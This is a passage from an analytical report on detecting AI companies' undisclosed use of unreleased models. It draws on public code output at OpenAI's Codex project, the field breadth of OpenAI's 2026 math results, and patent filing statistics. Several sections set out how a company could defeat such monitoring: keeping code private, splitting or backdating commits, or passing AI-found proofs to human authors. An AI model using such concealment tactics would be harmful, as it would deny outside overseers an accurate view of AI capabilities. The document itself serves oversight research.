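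Most of the new sites have not been traced to any company. Most of the finds were a handful of posts, and much of the evidence has not been independently confirmed. Volunteers could read the messages but couldn't see who was running the agents. Habits of wording may be characteristic of a model rather than its developer, and if the model is public, any customer's agents could produce the same phrases. Nobody has published how many matching posts came from someone other than the developer, so the false positive rate is unknown.

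Researchers usually read a paper before they post it, so a name invented by an agent is unlikely to survive in the main text. It might survive in a long appendix, a data file or a computer-generated log that nobody checked. An analyst would still need an earlier text with the same name and a known owner, as the volunteers had with the German wiki.

Publishing the clues also makes them less useful. Once a list of names and phrases is online, pranksters can copy them, and other companies' agents may find and repeat them. A match in a post that predates the list is therefore stronger evidence than a later one. The company can also filter the listed phrases out of whatever its agents write next.

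## Output too large for a human day: OpenAI's public code

Working speed is easier to track in software than in papers, because each change to a public project has a date and an account name. In July 2026 Epoch AI published a study of the engineers who build Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose source code is public. It is the closest known attempt to measure an AI company's internal speed-up from what the company publishes. Epoch counted the days on which a single engineer produced more code than a person could have written in 24 hours without AI.

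### Counting the hours in a day's code

Programmers on a shared project submit their work as pull requests, bundles of changes that colleagues review and merge into the main code. Epoch AI collected 7,524 pull requests merged between April 2025 and June 2026. Nearly 500 accounts contributed, but the main analysis covers 41 official collaborators with permission to edit the project.

Three AI models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then estimated how long one experienced engineer who already knew the project would need to produce the change in each pull request without AI. They read the description, the number of lines changed in each file and a sample of the code, and were told to judge difficulty more than length. Epoch AI took the middle of the three estimates and divided it evenly among the days on which the contributor had saved work toward that change. A "contributor-day"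 is the total of one contributor's estimated hours for one date.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | At least 12 hours of work | At least 24 hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% (0.7–5.8) |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% (0.3–1.8) |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% (0.5–2.0) |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% (4.1–6.5) |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% (6.8–9.9) |

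The ranges in brackets are 90% confidence intervals. In spring 2026, about 69 of 844 contributor-days reached 24 hours, compared with 2 of 101 a year earlier.

Nobody works more than 24 hours in a day, so if a day's code really would have taken an engineer 30 hours to write by hand, the engineer had help. Hiring can't explain the result, because the measure applies to one person at a time. The measure also doesn't require an estimate of normal output, which an analyst would need to decide whether a laboratory has published too many papers.

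### When 24 estimated hours fit into a working day

The clock limits real hours, however, and the judges estimate the hours of an imaginary engineer. Amy Deng of METR developed the method on transcripts of seven colleagues' coding sessions and checked it against 34 human estimates. The AI's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of the human ones, and usually too high. Engineers also specialize, so they often do their own tasks faster than a generic "experienced engineer" would. Suppose the judge doubles the true time and the real engineer works 1.5 times as fast as the imaginary one. The real time is then

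$$\frac{24}{2 \times 1.5} = 8 \text{ hours}$$

An ordinary working day would exceed the supposedly physical limit even without AI. Epoch AI acknowledges that even Deng's check doesn't carry over directly, because Epoch's judges read code changes instead of transcripts. The three judges ranked the pull requests in nearly the same order, but for the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest.

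A constant error would distort the trend less. If the judges always doubled the true time, the last column would actually count days with at least 12 hours of work, and those would still have become more common. Random errors also inflate the column. Far more days fall just below the cutoff than just above it, so the errors move more days above it than below it.

The dates can be wrong too. An engineer who works for a week and saves the changes only on Friday appears to have done 40 hours of work that day. Epoch AI relies on the dates of saved changes and has no independent record of when people worked. But saving up work only moves hours between days, so an analyst could add up each engineer's estimated hours over a 30-day month and look for totals above 720, the number of hours in the month.

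If several people used one account, their hours would also add up. Epoch AI made this less likely by leaving out automated accounts and keeping to official collaborators. It also removed six pull requests whose titles showed they imported code written elsewhere or restored previously merged code, but an import with an ordinary title would have stayed in.

AI may also write longer code to do the same job. In an early 2025 experiment, METR randomly chose which tasks open-source developers could use AI on. For the ten developers who had tasks both with and without AI, METR researcher Kwa gives a range of 1.22 to 2.57 times as much added code on the tasks with AI. Epoch AI's judges estimate the time needed for the exact code merged, so they may count hours for lines a person would never have typed.

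Most of these errors could also have affected the 2025 figures, so those figures are a useful rough comparison. Only about 9 of the 1,000 contributor-days in the second half of 2025 reached 24 hours. This is a better baseline than the 2 of 101 from the project's first weeks, and the later rise is steeper when measured from it. However, the confidence intervals treat every day as independent, and a few prolific people among the 41 could account for much of the increase.

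The 2025 figures are not a false positive rate, because the engineers already had AI tools, including Codex. Measuring that rate would require running the same judges on projects from before AI coding assistants existed, when AI could not have caused any 24-hour days. Even that might understate today's error rate, since wordy code becomes a bigger problem as AI writes more of it.

### What OpenAI's own figures confirm

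OpenAI has published usage data that serve as partial ground truth. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that almost all active OpenAI workers use Codex every week. By June 11, 2026, Codex produced 99.8% of staff's combined Codex and ChatGPT output. The median researcher generated more than 50 times as much in June as in November 2025. Over roughly the same period, the share of 24-hour days in Epoch AI's data rose from 1% to 8%.

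So the engineers behind those days were almost certainly using AI. The method succeeded here, but the case was easy because nobody doubted that people who build an AI coding tool also use it. The usage data don't show how many hours the engineers saved.

The method misses much of the AI use at OpenAI. About 92% of contributor-days in the spring of 2026 had output equivalent to less than 24 hours of human work, although nearly everyone at the company was using Codex. A day of ordinary-looking output is therefore almost no evidence that an engineer works without AI. OpenAI also has too few non-users left to measure how often the method wrongly flags people who work without AI.

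### A stronger model or more copies of a public one

The physical limit applies to people, not to what a customer can get out of public AI, since anyone who can pay can run several agents at once. Deng's transcripts came from Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding tool. She estimated that in January 2026 it let her seven colleagues finish their AI-assisted tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as without AI. At 13 times, a person can do in less than two hours what would take an estimated 24 hours without AI. The colleague with the largest speedup ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between about 1 and 1.5.

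METR was using a public product, but an investigator who treated 24-hour days as a sign of a hidden model might well have flagged METR.

OpenAI's engineers would probably produce more than paying customers even if both used the same model. Johnston and colleagues note that the company doesn't limit how much AI its staff may use, and that employees share a lot of advice on how to use it.

Code output has surged everywhere, too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, recorded about a billion saved changes in all of 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year.

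Epoch AI compared OpenAI's engineers only with their own past, and did not set out to detect a hidden model. To look for one, a researcher could run the judges on similar projects at companies that spend heavily on public agents but build no models of their own. If OpenAI's engineers pulled ahead a few months before a new model was released, and the others caught up soon after, an unreleased model would be a plausible cause. As in the event studies of preprints, the release date would have to come from outside the output data. The judges would also have to stay the same throughout, because switching them could make the engineers appear to speed up or slow down.

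### From more code to faster research

Epoch AI warns that its estimate is an upper bound on the time saved. Without AI, engineers would have built less or built something else, rather than spending 30 hours writing the same code.

A worked example in *Task Substitution and Uplift*, by METR (2026), shows how large the difference can be. Without AI, an engineer needs one hour to write a document and five to write a pull request. With AI, each takes one hour. The example assumes that the value of the work is

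$$\text{value} = \sqrt{\text{documents} \times \text{pull requests}}$$

An engineer who wants the most value from an eight-hour day then spends half of it on each task, with or without AI. That gives 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request without AI, and 4 of each with it. The output with AI would have taken 4 + 20 = 24 hours by hand, so the day looks three times as productive, but its value has risen only 2.24 times, from 1.79 to 4.

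METR staff use the name "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it easy. In Deng's check, one colleague would have skipped 3.5 of 8 pull requests without AI, which made up about 47% of the estimated time.

Kwa tried in July 2026 to get from code to research speed. The starting point was Anthropic's statement that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, a figure that Anthropic itself calls "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa's simplest model, a standard one in economics, combines code with everything else a researcher does:

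$$U = M^{\beta}$$

*M* is the growth in code, β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and *U* is the gain in their total output if AI helps only with code. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, *U* is 2.83.

The result hardly changes if code and other work are better or worse substitutes than this model assumes. If extra code is of little use without more of everything else, researchers would spend less time coding. To produce eight times the code, they would then have to write it about 23 times as fast, and the hours freed for other work would bring the gain to 2.75. If code can replace most other work, they would code nearly all day at only about four times the old speed, and the gain would be 3.07.

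The result is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa set at roughly the median of the values that colleagues and others thought reasonable. Because the cube root of 8 is 2, the gain in the simple model is above 2 only if researchers used to spend more than a third of their time coding.

The estimated gain also depends on whether eight times the code is eight times as much useful code. In a version of the model where AI speeds up important code less than routine code, the gain falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. If AI code is also 1.83 times as wordy, it falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa still considers a gain above 2 likely, with a central estimate of about 2.5. Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush thinks wordiness and low-value code could together reduce the true growth in code to about 2.5 times, which would be a gain of only 1.6 in the simple model. Rush also objects to drawing such a large conclusion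 from one metric.

A gain for researchers isn't the same as faster AI progress, which also requires computing power for experiments. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which researchers' labor counts for slightly more than half:

$$\text{speed-up of progress} = U^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

Here *C* is the growth in computing power. With *C* held at 1, Kwa's 2.83 becomes a speed-up of 1.77, and Rush's numbers give about 1.3.

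According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff have since worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That would put AI's contribution at about 1.8 times, very close to the 1.77 from Kwa's model, but with ranges this wide the match could easily be luck.

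Outsiders can't check much of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. In August, the company had told the public that the speed-up was not yet twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of that August report gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. Public code won't settle whether the speed-up has reached twofold if people with internal data can't tell.

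Google's experience suggests that automating parts of AI research and development doesn't necessarily speed up the whole process. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reports that AI was taking over some components of this work, with people still involved, but that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration."

At Anthropic, where AI writes most of the code, METR found that progress was about twice as fast as before. Part of the difference between Anthropic and Google may come from how progress was measured at each company. But Google's result also fits the explanation that the work AI has not taken over limits progress, and even Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise cautions that overall progress probably won't keep up with the growth in its researchers' code and experiments.

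Google's own account is not entirely settled. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in its growing capabilities. He said this in late November, so the situation may have changed since the October report. People also tend to speak more loosely in an interview about a successful product than in a safety report.

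### Keeping the code out of sight

A company can defeat this method by not publishing its code. Codex is a product that runs on customers' computers, and OpenAI chose to develop it publicly. The code that trains new models would reveal far more about research speed, and AI companies have strong commercial reasons to keep it private. A hidden model could do most of its work on that private code without contributing to any public project.

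A company can keep a public project going while doing the work in private and releasing it later. If it published a finished version every few months as one large import, Epoch AI's rules would correctly exclude the import, because nobody could tell how many people wrote it or over how many days. The drawback is that outside contributors, of whom Codex has had more than 400, would be working on an old version of the code.

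Hiding the signal while leaving the code public is even easier. Four engineers can each submit a quarter of a change that would have taken 32 hours by hand, so that each appears to have done a normal day's work. The software that records changes also lets users set the dates. A company could spread a weekend's output over the following month, and an outsider with only the public record would see a steady, believable pace.

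## Results across many fields from an unreleased model: OpenAI in 2026

Epoch AI measured how much code one engineer produced in a day. An outsider could also measure an organization's field breadth, which is how widely its output spreads over different fields. People take years to learn a research field, so a small group that suddenly solves hard problems in eight of them has either hired widely or found some other help.

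In 2026, unreleased OpenAI models produced results in many branches of mathematics, and the company announced their role. Because that role is known, the results are a good test case for detection. We can ask what outsiders would have noticed if OpenAI had published the same papers under human names.

### From one disproof to hundreds of results

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than *n*. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs, for some fixed δ > 0. Staff had been testing the general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős's problems. Its proof used algebraic number theory, which few people expected to matter for this question. According to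 Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the company privately asked several outside mathematicians to verify the proof.

Ten more results followed on August 1, from an internal version of Astra, the company's next major model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* covers four areas of pure mathematics (group theory, operator algebras, extremal combinatorics and high-dimensional geometry) and four closer to computing (coding theory, quantum complexity, arithmetic circuit complexity and lattice-based cryptography). The computing used to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at the prices of Sol, a public OpenAI model. Staff wrote the manuscripts with Astra's help, and Astra translated each proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

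OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, first to a limited set of organizations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed the release to add safety tests because Astra's hacking ability might have reached the company's "critical" threshold.

By then OpenAI had another unreleased model, which produced its Navier–Stokes solution in September. On October 6 the company published a much larger batch of that model's results. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) puts the number at 372, almost all of them from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in eleven led to a published result. In *Sharing AI progress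 in mathematics*, OpenAI wrote that it was still working on releasing the model.

### What if people had signed the papers?

If the May disproof had been published under human authors' names, it would have looked like one remarkable paper. Mathematicians sometimes solve an old problem with tools from another branch, and a single number theorist among the authors would have been enough to explain the method. One paper also can't show breadth across fields.

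The ten August papers would have looked much stranger together than separately. Specialists' reactions give us a fair idea of how they would have read each paper alone. One gave the first known example of a non-sofic group, a set of symmetries that finite shuffles cannot approximate. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned at first, but then studied the proof as if a human had written it. Howlett, in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, reports that Fournier-Facio and colleagues found the proof less novel than it had appeared. Its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-authored both, called the proof "creative and at the same time elementary". The sphere-packing result depended on an argument from another 2016 paper, which OpenAI had not properly credited.

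A specialist who saw only one of these papers might therefore have taken it for very good human work with careless citations. It was suspicious that one company had produced all ten, but someone would have had to follow the company's whole output to notice. A group theorist has no particular reason to compare a paper on groups with one on quantum games.

I expect such a person would have suspected AI quickly. Mathematicians who solve a famous problem have usually given talks and shared partial results first, and here those would have been missing for ten problems at once. But it would have been harder to show that the AI was undisclosed. Public models were already good at mathematics, and even after OpenAI's announcement, thezvi wrote in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that nobody knew how much better Astra was than the best public models.

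There was also little time to detect Astra's internal use, since only 33 days passed between the August results and its release. If OpenAI had held the papers back for six weeks, which is not long for a mathematics paper, readers could have assumed that the results came from the public Astra. The May disproof came 106 days before the release, but OpenAI did not name the model behind it, so it may not have been an early Astra.

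People would have noticed 372 papers appearing at once, whoever signed them. But the number of results is a poor guide to the model's strength. A weaker model that solved only 1% of the problems it tried could also produce 372 results, given about 37,000 suitable problems and enough computing power. To judge the model's strength, outsiders would also need to know how many problems it failed to solve, which companies seldom publish. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that OpenAI had not disclosed this number for Astra in August.

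### Measuring field breadth

The simplest common measure of breadth is Shannon entropy, which is low when most papers are in one field and high when they are spread evenly over many. The Rao–Stirling index, named after the statistician C. R. Rao and the policy researcher Andy Stirling, also takes into account how far apart the fields are:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i \qquad\qquad RS = \sum_{i \neq j} d_{ij}\, p_i\, p_j$$

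Here $p_i$ is the share of papers in field *i*, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between fields *i* and *j*, from 0 (the same) to 1 (unrelated). Analysts often estimate these distances from citations, treating two fields as close if their papers cite similar work. Entropy is easier to read as $e^H$, the effective number of fields. An organization that divides its papers equally among five fields has an effective number of five. The Rao–Stirling index is the average distance between the fields of two papers picked at random, where the same paper may be picked twice.

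Take an invented laboratory that publishes ten papers a year, eight on machine learning and two on statistics. Its entropy is

$$H = -0.8 \ln 0.8 - 0.2 \ln 0.2 = 0.50$$

which gives 1.6 effective fields. Let the distance be 0.2 between any two subjects close to machine learning, 0.8 between any of those and pure mathematics, and 0.4 between two branches of pure mathematics. The first row of the table is the laboratory as it started, and the others are different ways its next year could turn out.

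| Ten papers | Effective number of fields | Rao–Stirling index |
|---|---|---|
| 8 machine learning, 2 statistics | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| 4 machine learning, 2 statistics, 1 in each of four branches of pure mathematics | 5.0 | 0.46 |
| 4 machine learning, 2 statistics, 1 each in vision, speech, translation and robotics | 5.0 | 0.15 |
| 8 machine learning, 1 statistics, 1 group theory | 1.9 | 0.18 |

In the second row, the laboratory has moved into pure mathematics, and both entropy and the Rao–Stirling index jump. In the third, it has moved only into neighboring subjects, but entropy rises just as much because it does not account for the distance between subjects. The Rao–Stirling index does, so it clearly distinguishes the two cases.

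But with only ten papers, neither measure is stable. In the last row, one group theory paper nearly triples the Rao–Stirling index, and a visiting mathematician could account for such a paper.

Luck alone can produce bigger jumps. A laboratory that publishes ten papers a year, each with a 10% chance of being in a distant field, has a 35% chance of publishing no such papers in one year and a 26% chance of publishing at least two in the next. So about 9% of such laboratories would seem to break into new fields even though nothing about them had changed. If the two papers were in different branches of pure mathematics and the rest were on machine learning, the Rao–Stirling index would rise from 0 to 0.26.

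Publishing more also makes an organization look broader. If a laboratory's papers fall evenly into 20 fields, ten papers will cover about eight of them on average, and 50 papers about 18. Its measured entropy would rise sharply just because it published five times as much, which ordinary AI use might help it do. An analyst can correct for this by drawing the same number of papers at random from each year. The Rao–Stirling index is much less affected. On average it is 10% too low with ten papers and 2% too low with 50. Multiplying by *n*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of papers, removes this bias but doesn't make the index less noisy.

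The effective number also depends on how finely the analyst divides the fields. For the ten August results, it is 7.6 when they are sorted into OpenAI's eight areas, but 2.0 when they are sorted into just mathematics and theoretical computer science, with coding theory in the second group. The analyst has to choose the categories before seeing the papers, because someone who chose them afterward could get almost any answer.

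### Does using AI broaden research?

If ordinary AI use made everyone's research broader, a broader range at one company would be weak evidence that it was using an undisclosed model. The evidence so far on whether it does is mixed, and none of it measures the effect directly.

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* later accepted, found that AI use is associated with a narrower range of research topics. They examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and used a language model to identify about 311,000 that applied AI methods. They then represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together, and compared how widely samples of AI papers and other papers were spread. The median "diameter" was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers. The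 AI papers also had lower entropy, meaning that they clustered more heavily on certain problems. Hao and colleagues think the main reason is that AI is easiest to apply where data is already plentiful.

This is weak evidence about a company like OpenAI. The study left out mathematics and computer science, and most of the AI in it was older machine learning, such as programs that classify images. Its evidence on language models is preliminary. It also relied on titles and abstracts to find AI papers, so it would miss any use of AI not mentioned there.

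A more basic difficulty is that science as a whole can narrow while every laboratory broadens. If ten laboratories each work in a different field and all move half their work into protein structure, each goes from one field to two, but the effective number of fields for the whole group drops from 10 to 6.3. An analyst therefore can't use a finding about all of science to know what to expect from one organization.

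Kusumegi and colleagues, whose estimates of output the economists disputed, found that AI users drew on more varied sources. After apparently adopting AI, authors were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four months newer and slightly less cited. How the researchers dated adoption probably matters less here, because these findings concern the papers' features, not their number. They also found a similar pattern using the date when Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its search engine Bing, in February 2023. After that, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books at a 26.3% higher rate, compared with people who came from Google.

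But researchers can read more widely without publishing in more fields. For example, a geometer who cites a number theory textbook may still be writing about geometry. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) argues that AI may make it easier to search near existing knowledge while limiting more distant searches, and concludes that theory alone can't determine its net effect on creativity.

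There is better evidence on what usually happens when people change fields without much help. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how far researchers moved from their earlier work, using millions of papers and patents. The further they moved, the less impact the new work tended to have, and this penalty has grown over the past five decades.

The penalty suggests that an analyst could learn more by looking for strong work in a new field by people who have never worked in it than by looking at breadth alone. A company whose existing staff did this repeatedly would be much more unusual than one that only published on more subjects. In mathematics, an analyst can judge the work without waiting for citations by checking how long the problem had been open and how many people had tried to solve it. However, a good public model may supply the knowledge that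 newcomers lack. If so, the penalty will shrink for everyone, and the test will start to flag people who are only using a public model.

### Innocent reasons for a wider range

Hiring is the most obvious cause of false alarms. A company that recruits a group theorist will probably publish some group theory. An analyst can remove most of these cases by leaving out any paper with an author who had already published in the paper's field. After a merger, a fair baseline includes the earlier papers of both organizations.

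Outside collaborators are harder to account for. If a paper has one company author and five from a university, the university authors may have supplied all the expertise in the field. Excluding every such paper would prevent this false alarm, but it would also exclude any paper in which a hidden model did the work and the collaborators checked it.

Public models are the biggest problem for detection, because a mathematics department could now use them to broaden its research quite suddenly, without new hires or undisclosed AI use. In February 2026, organizers of the First Proof challenge gave entrants a week to have AI models solve ten research-level questions from various areas of mathematics. With varying amounts of human help, the models solved more than half, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In August, OpenAI was offering 100,000 scientists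 and mathematicians free access to its best public models, and a quarter of that month's mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI.

Anthropic also had an unreleased model that was good at mathematics. Axios' *AI is changing math* reports that, by early September, a research version of Claude had improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis. It spent a day and a half on the problem and coordinated about 60 subagents. An unexplained result from a university could therefore have come from either company's unreleased model, a public model, or a person.

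Even the claim that a result is new can be wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) recounts that GPT-5 had found existing solutions in papers unknown to Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that tracks the problems. Bloom called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post.

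An outsider who counted solved problems would have made the same mistake. A problem may be listed as open only because the list's editor hasn't read the paper that solved it, so a good literature search can look like a burst of discoveries. The outsider would also have been wrong to infer an unreleased model, since GPT-5 was public. In August OpenAI again overstated the novelty of its results, and later corrected its claim that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI made these mistakes with access to all the records, so an analyst with only the papers will need specialists in every field involved.

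Specialists can tell whether a claimed result is real when they take the time to check. Bloom, who had rejected the 2025 claim, helped verify the May disproof and called the August results "big news".

### Giving the results to other people

The easiest way for a company to avoid a breadth signal is to stay out of other fields. OpenAI's results covered many subjects because the company chose to test its models on open problems and publish the solutions. A company that used a hidden model only to build better AI would have nothing to publish on group theory or sphere packing, so its range of publications would stay as narrow as before, however strong the model was. This is probably the most common way the method would fail, and it doesn't require the company to deceive anyone.

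A company that did want the results to appear could pass them to outside authors. If it had given the ten August proofs to ten mathematicians at ten universities, each a specialist in the right field, the company's own breadth would not have changed. Each university would have had one more good paper, by someone whose earlier work made it believable. None of the measures above would have flagged these papers.

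OpenAI took the opposite position in August, writing that putting human names on a proof that came entirely from an AI would misrepresent both the system's contribution and human intellectual work. A more secretive company could get AI work published under human names without asking anyone to lie outright, by giving a mathematician the main idea and letting them work out the proof. After the May disproof, outside mathematicians used its ideas in papers on several other problems, including one on the sums and products of numbers and one on how fast a computer can find the two points furthest apart. They were openly building on a published result, but their papers could have looked much the same if they had heard the idea in private.

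The company would give up the credit and have to trust ten more people. These people would have good reason to keep quiet, since admitting that they had signed a machine's proof could ruin their reputations. But they would also have to defend the work in seminars, where colleagues may ask how they thought of it, and an awkward answer could start a rumor.

An analyst might instead look for authors' shared ties to a company, such as grants, consulting work or early access to its models. If several mathematicians with ties to the same company all solved old problems within a few months, that would be worth asking about. But AI companies now have such ties with a great many mathematicians, most of whom are presumably doing their own work with the tools everyone else has.

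## Patent filings by AI companies

Patents put inventions on a dated public record, and nuclear inspectors already read them for early signs of what a country is working on. However, very few patents come from the companies most likely to have a hidden AI model. Companies have more commercial reason to patent an invention than to hold on to a proof, since they give up little money by handing proofs to outside mathematicians, while a patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for about 20 years in exchange for publishing a description of it.

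*Inventing AI* (2026), a report by the patent data company IFI CLAIMS, counts 27 US applications from OpenAI in 2025 and 7 from Anthropic. It finds no patents from the Chinese developer DeepSeek or from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Google had 671 US applications related to AI, and Samsung had 682.

### What a change in these numbers could prove

Suppose a company has *a* applications one year and *b* the next. If its rate of filing hasn't changed, each of the *a* + *b* applications is equally likely to fall in either year, so the chance that at least *b* of them fall in the second year is

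$$P = \sum_{k=b}^{a+b} \binom{a+b}{k} \frac{1}{2^{a+b}}$$

| Company | US AI applications, 2025 | Chance that luck alone gives a 25% rise | Chance that luck alone gives a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 671 | about 1 in 100,000 | practically none |
| OpenAI | 27 | 22% | 0.2% |
| Anthropic | 7 | 40% | 9% |

If Anthropic's patent applications doubled from 7 to 14, an outsider still couldn't rule out chance. A doubling at OpenAI looks easier to distinguish from chance, but the formula assumes that applications arrive independently, and companies often file several at once to cover one product. If OpenAI's applications came in groups of three, they would double by chance about 6% of the time.

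OpenAI's count has risen much faster than that. IFI CLAIMS found fewer than five patents from the company about two years earlier, and 35 applications worldwide for 2025. This jump is too large to be luck, but a change of policy can explain it. *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026), from the United Nations intellectual property agency WIPO, notes that OpenAI had only just begun to file in 2024.

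### Filings or publications?

Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* reports that OpenAI "filed" 27 US applications in 2025, and IFI CLAIMS uses the same word. The figures almost certainly count applications *published* in 2025, most of which the companies had filed earlier.

IFI CLAIMS appears to count published applications rather than all applications filed. Its *Definitions and terms* says that the company sometimes uses "filing" and "application" interchangeably, and defines a pending patent as a published document. Its *2025 U.S. Trends & Insights* gives 393,344 US applications across all technologies for 2025, only 132 fewer than the number of published applications in StatNano's *Published patent applications in USPTO (Patent)*. By comparison, John Squires (2026), director of the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), told Congress in *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark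 Office* that the office received about 475,233 new applications in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025.

IFI CLAIMS announced that US applications fell 9% in 2025 and, in *U.S. Patent Applications Decrease Dramatically One Year After Reaching Record High* (2026), wondered whether firms were relying more on trade secrets. But Squires reports that new filings rose 2% that year, so an analyst who mistook the 9% drop for a fall in filings would have seen a false sign of growing secrecy.

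### The 18-month delay

US law requires the patent office to publish an application promptly once 18 months have passed since the earliest filing date the applicant relies on (OpenJurist, *35 USC 122*). If a company uses a hidden model to invent something and first files in March 2026, the application will normally become public in September 2027. If OpenAI had applied for a patent on the day it published Astra's ten results, the application would appear in February 2028, about 17 months after the model's release.

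The wait between filing a patent application and its publication can look shorter than it is. IPWatchdog's *The Myth of the 18-Month Delay in Publishing Patent Applications* (2015) found that 55% of the applications published in June 2015 had come out within 12 months of filing. But many companies start with a provisional application, a cheap placeholder that secures a date for an invention they already have, and file the full version up to a year later. The 18-month delay runs from the placeholder, so the full application can appear as little as six months after the company files it.

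The 2025 counts therefore mostly cover inventions first filed between mid-2023 and mid-2024, so they can't reflect the models that OpenAI and Anthropic were using internally in 2026.

Patents are more useful for looking back, because each one has a filing date that the company can't later change. In 2027, an analyst could test the best public model from March 2026, if it is still available, on the problem behind a patent filed that month. If the model solved the problem easily, the patent would not be evidence of a hidden model. If it failed, the invention might have come from a hidden model or from a good engineer.

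### Applications the public never sees

A company can also ask the patent office not to publish its application. According to USPTO's *Requests for Nonpublication* (2022), the company must make this request when it files, and must certify that it has not applied and will not apply for a patent on the same invention in any country that publishes applications after 18 months. The application then stays unpublished until the office grants the patent. Squires gives an average of 27.9 months from filing to a final decision, so the request adds about ten months of secrecy. Most applicants who file only in the United States have not made this request.

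Some patent applications are never published. The U.S. Code (2011) exempts provisional applications and any application that is no longer pending. A company can file, take more than a year to decide whether to pursue the patent, and withdraw before the application is published at 18 months. The counts from IFI CLAIMS are therefore minimums.

The government can also impose secrecy on patent applications. USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) explains that if the head of an interested agency thinks publication would harm national security, the commissioner for patents must issue a secrecy order. The order blocks publication and the grant of a patent for a year, and agencies can renew it repeatedly. One type of order mainly controls exports, another treats the application's contents as classified, and a third covers everything else.

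Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity* collects the patent office's yearly figures on secrecy orders. The office imposed 356 new orders in fiscal 2024, up from 125 the year before, which brought the number in effect to 6,471. The only available sources for fiscal 2025 are informal. bikepaths' *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, an unsigned web article, gives 102 new orders, 30 withdrawn and 6,543 in effect. The article is dated 2024, which must be wrong because it includes fiscal 2025 figures. Its total is probably right, since it equals the 2024 total plus the new orders minus those withdrawn, and qav2's *Your patent sucks*, a video transcript, gives the same number. The transcript also says that 18 of the year's orders fell on private inventors.

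Secrecy orders are too rare to explain why AI companies have so few patents. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) reports about 50 a year out of 600,000 applications. Even the 356 orders of 2024 were fewer than one per thousand new filings. The orders could matter for a few subjects. The National Security Agency, which reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, sponsored two of the new orders in fiscal 2024. Outsiders see only the totals, so they can't tell which companies the orders affect.

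Trade secrets are a much more likely explanation. A patent has to describe the invention well enough for a specialist to reproduce it. If OpenAI patented a better way to train models, rivals could read the method and use it in their own data centers, where OpenAI would probably never detect it. A new interface is safer to patent because anyone can see when a competitor copies it. WIPO finds that OpenAI's patents mostly cover product features such as code generation and text editing, and infers that the company still relies mainly on trade secrets and speed. OpenAI has also promised to use its patents only defensively, so it has less to gain from owning them.

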